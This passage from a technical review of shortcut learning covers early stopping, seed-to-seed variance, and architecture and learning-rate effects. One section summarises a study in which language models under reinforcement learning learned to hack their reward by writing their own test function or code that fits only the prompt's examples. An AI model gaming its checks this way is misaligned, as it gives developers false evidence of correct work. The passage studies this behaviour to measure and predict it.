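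The two studies share most of their researchers, but other researchers have reported similar trouble. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) found that class weighting destabilised training on CelebA because of the large imbalance, and used subsetting instead. On Waterbirds, class weighting gave the most stable worst-group accuracy.

### How the stopping point changes the verdict

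Idrissi and colleagues had tested most of the same methods three years earlier and reached different conclusions. They recommended against class subsetting and found class upsampling competitive with more complex methods. But they used validation data with group labels to pick the best epoch of each run, while LaBonte and colleagues trained to the end. The table shows results for the earlier study's best settings, averaged over five runs.

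| Training method | CelebA: best epoch (of 60) | CelebA: worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: best epoch (of 360) | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 40 | 79.7% | 257 | 85.5% |
| Class subsetting | 41 | 79.9% | 320 | 82.4% |
| Class upsampling | 19 | 82.9% | 109 | 86.1% |
| Group subsetting | 8 | 85.6% | 175 | 89.1% |
| Group upsampling | 6 | 84.3% | 3 | 87.6% |

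On CelebA, class upsampling beat class subsetting by 3 points at the best epoch in one study, but subsetting did better in another study that trained to the end. The 3-point gap is within the spread between runs, and the studies used different networks and settings, so timing may not fully explain the reversal. However, in the learning curves from Idrissi and colleagues, accuracy with both kinds of upsampling peaked early and then declined, while accuracy with group subsetting stayed more stable.

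When they allowed neither early stopping nor strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for group upsampling and 1.5 points for group subsetting. They suggest that upsampling with an early stop works like subsetting because the network has seen only some of the common examples by then. They calculate that their best CelebA run had seen 44% of the common examples after three epochs. By their formula, though, 44% is the figure for one epoch, and it would rise to about 83% after three epochs and 97% after the six in their results, so the similarity is weaker than they suggest.

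Without balancing, stopping early can be the wrong choice. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) first trained a network on only the majority group of an image dataset with a minority group of about 3%, then continued training on all the data. The network needed 469 more epochs on average to reach the nearby solution that accounts for both groups, although its weights had to change by only 0.6%. Gradients near the majority-only solution are tiny, so a run can appear to have finished long before it has learned the minority group. The table fits this pattern, since the unbalanced runs did best late in training. However, learning rates and epoch lengths also differed between methods.

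### Robustness that fades while accuracy rises

Fine-tuning can also have a temporary benefit that disappears by the end of training. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied *effective robustness*, which is how much better a model does on changed data than its ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − β(ordinary accuracy)

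Here β is a curve fitted to the scores of many finished models. ImageNet is a large photo collection, and ImageNetV2 is a newer test set built by the same procedure. For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the curve predicts 62.8% on ImageNetV2. If the model actually scores 65% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 65 − 62.8 = 2.2 points.

The researchers tested image networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. In networks pretrained on large and varied data, effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined. By the end, it was gone on ImageNetV2, but some remained on two other test sets. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% of the images that every comparison model got wrong.

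This differs from the collapse on CelebA because accuracy on both the ordinary and the changed data kept rising. Suppose the model in the example later reaches 80% on the ordinary data and 68.8% on the changed data. Its effective robustness is now zero, but it makes fewer mistakes on the changed data than it did before. Someone who wants the highest accuracy on changed data should keep the later checkpoint. The earlier one is more useful for combining with other models because its mistakes differ from theirs.

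None of the remedies that Andreassen and colleagues tried preserved effective robustness. Mixing images from the earlier training into fine-tuning failed even though it kept accuracy on the old task at 63% instead of 39%.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning harms robustness to new types of image less than robustness to tiny adversarial edits. Networks fine-tuned in full scored 73% on new types of image, compared with 61% when only the last layer was trained. These are absolute scores, so they are compatible with the earlier result, which measured margins above a trend. Both studies used natural differences between datasets rather than a planted shortcut, so neither shows that shortcut use grows late in fine-tuning.

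### Early stopping on biased validation data

*Early stopping* ends a run when a validation measure stops improving, and developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best value. It can prevent overfitting, but it can't catch problems that don't show up in the validation data.

If the validation data have the same bias as the training data, they can favour a checkpoint that relies on the shortcut. Suppose that ρ is 0.95 and a developer has to choose between two checkpoints:

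| Checkpoint | Aligned examples | Conflicting examples | Biased validation accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 96.1% | 69.5% |
| B | 94% | 85% | 93.6% | 89.5% |

The developer would keep A, although B is 20 points more accurate on unbiased data, because at this correlation strength one point of accuracy on aligned examples counts as much as 19 points on conflicting ones.

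CelebA's validation set contains 19,867 images, of which only 182 show blond men. If accuracy on blond men fell from 80% to 40%, average validation accuracy would fall by less than half a point. The same drop in a minority group would lower the average much more on Waterbirds, whose validation set is better balanced.

When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower, depending on the method. These differences are averages over four datasets, and they reflect the choice of training settings as well as the choice of epoch.

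Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept a strong bias in their validation data to match what they expect in fields such as medicine. They found that this left too few examples that conflict with the bias to choose models and settings reliably. They argue that studies with plenty of such examples overestimate how well corrections for shortcuts work in practice.

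### What a medical-imaging study found

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (November 2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh stopped each training run after 15 epochs without an improvement in validation loss. For chest X-rays and skin images, they added artificial shortcuts, such as a small square, to the training data and balanced these shortcuts across the classes in the validation data. For synthetic brain scans, however, the validation and test data kept the training bias.

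They measured shortcut use by the gap in detection rates between diseased patients whose images were aligned and those whose images were conflicting. On the brain scans, standard training on biased data produced a significantly larger gap than training on unbiased data. Their method uses a second network, trained on a small unbiased set, to guide the main one. It reduced the gap but did not close it. They conclude that the method can work without balanced validation data, although it still needs unbiased data to train the guide.

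Balanced validation data did not fix standard training either. When a square in a fixed position always accompanied the disease in the chest X-rays, the gap was 1.00, so the network detected every patient with the square and none without it. The gap was still 0.91 when the square was a strong but imperfect cue. Early stopping only helps if a run produces a good checkpoint, and these runs may never have done so. They may also have ended too soon, since 15 epochs is short compared with the delay Bachoc and colleagues measured.

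The study doesn't show how much harm the biased validation data did, because the researchers did not train the same model with both kinds of validation data. The brain-scan experiment also used a different network, task and shortcut.

### The price of choosing on unbiased data

Choosing a checkpoint by its unbiased accuracy requires knowing about the shortcut and collecting unbiased examples or labeling the groups. Many developers can do neither. Researchers who select models this way therefore use extra information, even if their training method uses no group labels. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, this information mattered more for selection than for training. Class upsampling, which uses no group labels in training, averaged 76.2% across the four datasets, only 2.6 points below group subsetting. Its accuracy fell by 13.1 points when model selection didn't use group labels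 either.

*Worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any class, is a possible substitute that needs only the ordinary labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it for comparisons where no group labels are available. LaBonte and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, though they were choosing between methods, not between checkpoints of one run. On CelebA, the same 40-point fall among blond men would lower accuracy on the blond class by only 2.4 points, which is easier to notice than the change in average accuracy but still easy to miss.

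Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80% on blond men. With 182 validation images, each measured score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 85.5% on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because similar checkpoints tend to make mistakes on the same images. To get a fair estimate, developers need to choose the checkpoint on one set of unbiased data and report its accuracy on a separate set.

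## How much do runs that differ only in the random seed disagree?

Training runs that differ only in the random seed usually get almost the same score on ordinary test data, but the resulting models can rely on a shortcut to very different degrees. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed this by fine-tuning BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, using labelled sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. BERT is a transformer that has already learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Every run started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

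In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. HANS, a separate test set, includes pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. The table shows how accuracy varied across the 100 runs.

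| Test examples | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All pairs that conflict with word overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – with a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| – with two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| – with a passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

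Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so a mean of 28% shows that most runs relied on the shortcut. Accuracy on aligned pairs was about 96%, so by the formula for two classes, the shortcut rate ranged from about 96% in the worst run to about 71% in the best. The seed made almost no difference for passive sentences, because every run failed on them.

On ordinary pairs, the runs had similar accuracy and mostly agreed on individual examples. Any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of them. A developer could not have told from the standard test which of the 100 models to avoid.

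### Why equal scores allow different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If few training and validation examples conflict with a shortcut, a model that relies on it can score almost as well as one that doesn't, and chance can determine which one a run produces.

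They contrast this with structural failures, in which the shortcut carries information that the intended feature lacks. In one case, doctors drew ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the marks. The best possible score on such data requires the shortcut, so every well-trained model should have the same fault. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a sign of underspecification. Agreement is harder to interpret, because all 100 BERT runs failed on passives even though the sentences contain everything needed for the right answer.

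Image networks showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different initial weights on ImageNet. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Another experiment measured a gender shortcut in 100 BERT models that had to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Across the models, the correlation between a model's gender preferences for different occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

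Picking the run with the best validation score would not have helped much. Across the 100 models, standard accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the gender measure and 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27) with HANS accuracy.

Some disagreement between runs is only measurement noise from small test sets. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images to estimate how much variation to expect by chance. For one skin type, with 109 images, the ten networks varied no more than expected by chance. For another, with 798 images, chance alone would rarely have produced as much variation as they found (p = 0.03).

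### Pretraining, initial weights and data order

D'Amour and colleagues produced their 100 BERT models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models 20 times, so the effects of the two stages can be separated. Their figures imply that the pretraining seed accounts for about 17% of the variance in HANS accuracy and the fine-tuning seed for most of the rest. This estimate is rough because there were only five pretraining runs.

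In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining with 25 seeds and released all the models. They fine-tuned each one five times on MNLI. Two fine-tuned models agreed on 88.3% of the HANS pairs that conflict with the shortcuts if they came from the same pretraining run, and on 81.9% if they came from different runs. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

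A new pretraining seed raised disagreement from 11.7% to 18.1% on the conflicting HANS pairs and from 6.4% to 9.9% on ordinary MNLI pairs. The paper describes the effect of pretraining as much larger on HANS, which is true in percentage points, but disagreement rose by about half in both cases. Runs disagree more on the conflicting pairs, whatever the source of the disagreement.

The pretraining seed mattered more in a test of gender bias in pronouns. For each pretraining seed, Sellam and colleagues averaged the bias measure over five fine-tuned models. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference. Fine-tuning changed all the weights on HANS, but in this test BERT's weights stayed frozen and only a small added network learned the task, so fine-tuning had little opportunity to change what BERT had learned in pretraining.

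Neither study separates initial weights from data order within pretraining, because each seed changed both. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) come closer to isolating data order in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They fine-tuned vision models to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. Their best model was a transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. They fine-tuned it on pairs of black squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

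Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to judge sameness in pictures, using five random seeds. Median accuracy was 97% or more on all three new kinds of picture, but one seed did much worse than the other four on all of them. A convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters had two poor seeds out of five. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute these differences to data order alone, because every run started from the same pretrained weights. However, they also added a new output layer to each network, so this conclusion holds only if that layer had the same initial weights in every run. The poor seeds may not have learned a shortcut. They failed on unfamiliar pictures, but the researchers did not identify a feature that they used instead of sameness.

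### The onset of reward hacking in repeated runs

The random seed can also affect when a model adopts a shortcut. The largest study of this, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. The runs used two sizes of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, and 33 combinations of model and training settings. They produced more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 hours of processor time.

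Each environment contained a deliberate loophole. In the main environment, used in 305 runs, the prompt named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the model's solution but did not show the function. The model could write its own version, and the program that calculated the reward would accept a pass on that version. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or the model's own. In the other environment, a model could earn full reward by writing code that worked only on the examples in the prompt.

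Automatic checks labelled every answer as correct, hacking or other. In the main environment, the hacking rate also includes answers whose code was right but whose tests were too weak, such as tests that would accept a program that always returns zero.

Deng and colleagues set the threshold for onset at half of the answers sampled in a step. If a run never reaches that level, they record its last step as the onset.

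In these experiments, a model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach the onset threshold than one that rarely hacked at first. The same starting model also reached it at very different times under different training settings, and even repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

Random sampling of answers could produce much of that last difference, because GRPO can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced one. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is a hack at the start and that each step samples 256 answers, the default in these experiments. Each step would then have a 2.5% chance of including at least one hack. About a tenth of runs would produce their first hack within four steps, while another tenth would still have produced none after 90.

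### Five real runs against a simulator

To predict onset without running the full training, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ignores the model's weights. For each programming problem, it stores three probabilities: that the model answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. The simulator picks the problems that the planned training would use at that step and draws random answers according to their probabilities.
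2. It compares each answer's reward with the others for the same problem, much as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities for all the problems, including those it did not pick, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

The simulator estimates the strength of these influences from real training runs, called reference runs. In the main test, the researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model under one set of training conditions. They then simulated the larger model 100 times under each of eight sets of conditions and compared the median onset with that of real runs.

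The researchers repeatedly split the ten real runs for each set of conditions into two groups of five, used one group to predict the median onset of the other, and compared the prediction error with the simulator's.

| Training conditions | Error of five real runs | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order of problems, shuffle 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Random order of problems, shuffle 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% |
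| Most-hacked problems first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Easiest problems first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| 64 answers per problem instead of 16 | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The zeros in the first row probably mean that most of these runs never reached the threshold, so their recorded onset was the last step. Without that row, the averages are 26.9% and 12.9%.

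The left-hand column is more useful for planning an experiment. Two groups of five runs that differed only in their seeds had median onsets that differed by about a quarter on average and by over 40% in two cases. A researcher comparing two training methods with five runs each could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the method.

This comparison makes the simulator look better than a comparison with the true median would. When one group of five runs happens to have late onsets, the other five must have earlier ones, so the gap between the groups is roughly twice the distance of either from the middle of all ten. Always predicting that middle value would give an error of around 12%, about the same as the simulator's. The result therefore shows that the simulator is accurate to within the noise of these runs, but it doesn't show that the simulator is twice as good as real training.

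The simulator was also hardly better than five real runs at predicting early onsets. When predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, its average loss was 0.079, against 0.083 for the five runs. A cautious developer would care more about that step than about the median onset, because it shows how long training can continue before hacking becomes a serious risk.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. This difference is much larger than the typical difference between two groups of five runs.

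The simulator learns a separate set of influences for each problem, so it works only for problems that appear in its reference runs. A developer with a new collection of problems would have to do new reference runs first. For the main test, the reference runs took about 133 processor hours, slightly less than three runs of the larger model.

### What a handful of seeds can establish

Many studies of shortcuts use three seeds, including the option-A experiment. Among Chou and Hoang's small transformers, one setting had 16 successes in 30 runs, so about half of the runs escaped the shortcut at some point. If the true success rate is 16/30, the chance that three new runs all give the same result is

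(16/30)³ + (14/30)³ = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25

In a quarter of three-seed studies of this setting, all three seeds would therefore agree. Most of those studies would report that the model always escapes the shortcut, and the rest would report that it never does.

A confidence interval shows how little three matching results can rule out. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for success rates in small samples. When all *n* runs succeed, its lower end at the 95% level is

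*n* / (*n* + 1.96²)

When all three of three runs succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 3/6.84, or 44%, so the result is compatible with a model that fails more than half the time. The Wilson formula is an approximation, and the more conservative exact method gives 29%.

| Number of runs | Chance that all agree if the true rate is 16/30 | Lowest plausible rate if all succeed (Wilson) | Lowest plausible rate if all succeed (exact) |
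|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 44% | 29% |
| 5 | 7% | 57% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 72% | 69% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 89% | 88% |

Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If one run in five fails, three runs will show no failures 51% of the time, and five runs will show none 33% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In the vision study, one failure in five runs gives a Wilson interval of 4–62% for the failure rate, and two in five gives 12–77%, so we cannot tell from these data which of the two networks is more reliable.

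When outcomes are mixed, even 30 runs leave the success rate quite uncertain. If 16 of 30 runs succeed, the interval is 36% to 70%, which is enough to show that both outcomes are common but not which is more likely.

The limited number of test examples adds uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of using sentences with swapped pronouns to reduce gender bias in BERT. One added a short stage of training to existing models, and the other pretrained new models on the altered text. The second method gave a lower average bias, 0.19 compared with 0.26. This difference was statistically significant when the researchers accounted only for the randomness of the seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also accounted for the test covering just 60 occupations (p = 0.13). Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples and recalculates the result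 each time.

### Averages that describe no run

Running more seeds does not help much if a study reports only their mean. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. Two rules fitted every training question. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim has eaten" becomes "Has the dog that can swim eaten?" The surface rule moves the first auxiliary verb instead, which gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" On test sentences where the rules differ, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the surface rule.

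In one setting, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and these networks applied neither the correct rule nor the surface rule consistently. On the same data, most six-layer networks scored 100%, while some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had followed the correct rule and 30% the surface rule, their mean would also have been 70%, although no run scored close to that. A developer could train several six-layer networks and keep one that works, but changing the seed would not reliably fix a three-layer network.

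In the 70/30 example, the standard deviation is 46 points, so one standard deviation above the mean would be an impossible accuracy of 116%. A reader who checks this can tell that the scores don't cluster around the mean. The median can be just as misleading as the mean. It is 100% in this example, but it would drop to 0% if slightly more than half of the runs followed the surface rule.

Zhao and colleagues found the same two peaks when they measured the loss, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so the peaks are not a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. In a separate experiment, they replaced the last layers of a language model with random weights and trained it further with 80 seeds. Across the runs, the loss on multiple-choice exam questions split into clusters, but the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. As with BERT, the ordinary measure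 did not show that the runs had diverged.

Averaging learning curves creates a similar problem. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy on conflicting examples, the first at epoch 1,000, the next at epoch 2,000, and so on to epoch 10,000. The average curve climbs 10 points every 1,000 epochs and looks like slow, steady learning, even though every run learned abruptly. At each epoch, the average equals the share of runs that have jumped, so the curve's slope depends on how widely the jumps are spread over time, not on how quickly any model changes.

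An average can also stay flat while individual runs change, if one run loses the intended rule as another learns it. Some of Chou and Hoang's transformers learned the rule and later lost it. Plotting every run as a separate thin line avoids both problems and requires no further training.

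## How do architecture, model family and training settings change the outcome?

Developers choose a model's architecture, learning rate and batch size, and each of these can change how much the model relies on a shortcut. Published comparisons sometimes reach opposite conclusions, partly because they use different correlation strengths or change several things at once.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

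*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compares three kinds of image network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every pixel to every neuron in its first layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them.

The researchers trained a vision transformer, a convolutional network and an MLP on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They added a white square, four pixels wide, to every training image, in a position that always matched the class (ρ = 1). The networks classified test images almost perfectly with the square but much worse without it. Accuracy fell most for the vision transformer and least for the convolutional network. The paper shows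 the size of these falls only in charts.

Suhail and Sethi also trained a second network to generate images that each classifier would assign to a given class. The images for the convolutional network had recognisable shapes, while those for the transformer were distorted and full of traces of the squares.

Architecture may not be the only reason for this ranking. The paper does not state the size of the networks, whether any were pretrained, or how long each one trained. Accuracy without the square also depends on how well a network could have learned the images without the shortcut. Vision transformers usually need pretraining or a lot of data, so one trained from scratch on a small dataset might score poorly even if its training images contained no shortcut. Training each architecture on images without squares would have controlled for this. The choice of shortcut matters too, because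 convolutional networks are largely insensitive to position by design, as Geirhos and colleagues noted.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, did train such controls. They fine-tuned a small vision transformer (DeiT-Ti) and three convolutional networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. In their biased version of CIFAR-10, a clearly visible handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph indicated the class. Waterbirds and CelebA had their usual shortcuts, background and gender. In all three datasets, ρ was above 0.99. The table shows error rates on unbiased test images, averaged over five runs.

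| Network | CIFAR-10: unbiased training | CIFAR-10: biased training | Waterbirds: unbiased training | Waterbirds: biased training | CelebA: unbiased training | CelebA: biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 3.4% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 19.9% | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 4.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 7.2% | 52.4% | 2.5% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 21.3% |
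| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 1.9% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 5.8% | 20.8% |

These results do not show that transformers generally do worse than convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the transformer lost 14 points from biased training, compared with 45 for VGG-11 and 10 for ConvNeXt-T, so convolutional networks had both the largest and the smallest losses. On CelebA, all four networks lost between 13 and 16 points.

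A network's performance after unbiased training seems to be a better guide. On CIFAR-10, the lower a network's error after unbiased training, the less it lost to the shortcut. A network whose pretrained features already separate the classes well may rely less on the corner digit. However, the networks also differ in size (ConvNeXt-T has about five times as many weights as DeiT-Ti), and four networks are too few to identify the cause.

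### Where in a network the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov mainly wanted to find out which layers are responsible for the damage. They divided each network into six blocks, from the first layer to the last, and trained some blocks on unbiased images and the rest on biased ones. They did this by training two copies of the network side by side. They trained the first copy only on unbiased images and, after every step, transferred its updated weights for the chosen blocks to the second copy. The second copy's remaining blocks adapted to these weights while training on biased images.

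If the error falls when the early blocks learn from unbiased images, those blocks must normally help the network pick up the shortcut. The paper calls this *encoding*. The table, calculated from the paper's results for each block, shows how much of the extra error disappeared when the first three blocks learned from unbiased images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (corner digit) | Waterbirds | CelebA (gender) |
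|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

The transformer encoded the corner digit and the background earlier than the convolutional networks did. All four networks encoded gender mainly in later blocks, presumably because it is a more abstract cue than a digit in a fixed place. The comparison between architectures is approximate because the researchers divided the transformer into equal parts but split the convolutional networks where image resolution drops.

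Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested the reverse, training the first five blocks on biased images and only the last layer on unbiased ones. Between an eighth and a third of the extra error remained, so the earlier blocks had kept most of the information about the intended feature. This fits the success of last-layer retraining. They call the remaining damage *forgetting* of the intended feature and attribute most of it to the last layer.

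No single block accounted for all of the extra error. In DeiT-Ti, the error reductions from training one block at a time on unbiased images added up to about 150% of the extra error. The blocks' contributions overlap, so fixing several together reduces error by less than the sum of fixing each one alone.

The dataset explained 46% of the variation in where encoding happened, and the architecture explained 26%. For forgetting, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) was the most important factor, at 34%. These measurements also helped predict which layers would benefit from a different learning rate, but not from a different weight decay. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that layer-specific remedies need to suit the dataset and the architecture.

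### Do higher learning rates strengthen shortcuts?

Suhail and Sethi found that all three of their architectures relied more on the white square when trained with a large learning rate. They suggest that large steps favour whatever is easiest to learn, while small steps give the model time to learn more meaningful features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found the opposite in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). In their experiments, unbiased accuracy generally rose with the learning rate across several architectures and datasets.

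| | Suhail and Sethi | Barsbey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation strength | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 or 0.975 in most of the artificial tasks |
| Shortcut | Position of a white square | Colour, a brighter second digit, image corruption and others |
| Learning rates | "Small" and "large", without values | A range for each task, up to the point where training failed or test accuracy fell by more than 25% |
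| End of training | Not stated | 100% training accuracy |
| Seeds | Not stated | At least three |

The most important difference is correlation strength. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large learning rates to errors on conflicting examples, which do not exist at ρ = 1.

Their explanation starts from the fact that large steps make a network's outputs grow quickly. Suppose a two-class network follows only the shortcut at ρ = 0.9. If it has fitted the shortcut exactly, it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9, and the aligned examples as a group influence the weights as much as the conflicting ones. Now suppose large steps double its outputs. The probability rises to 0.988, so the error is 0.012 on each aligned example and 0.988 on each conflicting one. The conflicting examples are only a tenth of the data, but they now have 90% of the total influence on the weights.

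A large learning rate has much the same effect as giving conflicting examples more weight in the loss. Barsbey and colleagues prove that, when a network follows the shortcut, the ratio of its loss on conflicting examples to its loss on aligned ones grows faster than exponentially as its outputs are scaled up. They argue that the resulting large updates repeatedly break up the parts of the network that rely on the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the network can keep those parts and memorise the conflicting examples instead.

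Barsbey and colleagues recorded the largest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training. Across learning rates, this share rose and fell closely with unbiased accuracy. The evidence is correlational, because the learning rate changes many other things as well. On images with two digits side by side, they also found that a high learning rate made the losses on aligned and conflicting examples less equal, contrary to the rival idea that large rates help by making them more equal. The average loss on aligned examples was about a hundredth of the loss on conflicting ones at a low rate, but less than a hundred-thousandth at a high rate.

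The stopping rule also matters. If Suhail and Sethi trained for the same number of epochs at every learning rate, the networks with a large rate would have got further through training. They separately found that accuracy without the square kept falling as training went on, so their learning-rate result could partly reflect how far each network had got. Barsbey and colleagues stopped each run once the network had fitted the whole training set, and they report similar results with other stopping rules and optimisers.

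The study excluded learning rates at which any seed lost more than 25% in test accuracy, which makes the trend look cleaner than it would otherwise. The results therefore show that raising the rate helps up to a point, not that the highest possible rate is best. What counts as high also depends on the model. For a pretrained transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy improved as the rate rose towards 0.0001, while the convolutional networks were trained at rates up to about 0.1 or higher.

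Barsbey and colleagues have much stronger evidence for data that include some conflicting examples. When no examples conflict (ρ = 1), the only direct evidence in this dispute comes from Suhail and Sethi, and it supports the opposite conclusion. LaBonte and Muthukumar also treat this extreme as a special case in their theory, because their proof that the shortcut stays dominant requires ρ to approach 1. An experiment that varied the learning rate at both ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.975, with the same networks and stopping rule, would settle most of the disagreement.

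Barsbey and colleagues found that, on coloured digits, the choice of learning rate changed unbiased accuracy by about 4 points in a fully connected network, 23 in ResNet-18 and 31 in ResNet-50. A study that trains every architecture at a single learning rate could therefore rank them differently than it would at another rate. For the same reason, a new method for reducing shortcut use should be compared with ordinary training at a well-chosen learning rate.

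### Batch size and noise

Batch size also affects how noisy training is. In *full-batch* training, every step uses the gradient from the whole training set. Small batches give a different random estimate of that gradient at each step. Li and colleagues argue that this randomness helps a network leave the shortcut, while noise in the images has the opposite effect.

In one experiment, networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with red and green as the shortcut at ρ = 0.9. On clean images, the networks shifted from colour to the digit, as described earlier. Adding random noise to the pixels made them rely more on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the label. At a given noise level, smaller batches reduced this reliance.

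Colour had an advantage from the start because it explains more of the variation in pixel values than the digit class does, 25.4% against 16.6% by the paper's calculation. The real gap is much wider because colour matches class in 90% of the images. Grouping the images by class would therefore explain about 16.3% of the variation even if the digits' shapes contributed nothing.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of batch size using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies. Its gradient can mainly strengthen the part of the network that handles the intended feature, or mainly the part that handles the shortcut. The payoff is how much the example's own loss falls after a step. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

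Each example's payoff depends on which strategy the other examples use. With one choice of values in the paper's formulas, an example using the intended strategy gets 1.1 if all the others use it too, but −0.55 if they all use the shortcut. An example using the shortcut gets 0.8 if all the others use it too, and 0.4 if they all use the intended strategy. Payoffs are highest when every example uses the intended strategy, but that strategy has a higher payoff than the shortcut only once about 66% of the examples use it.

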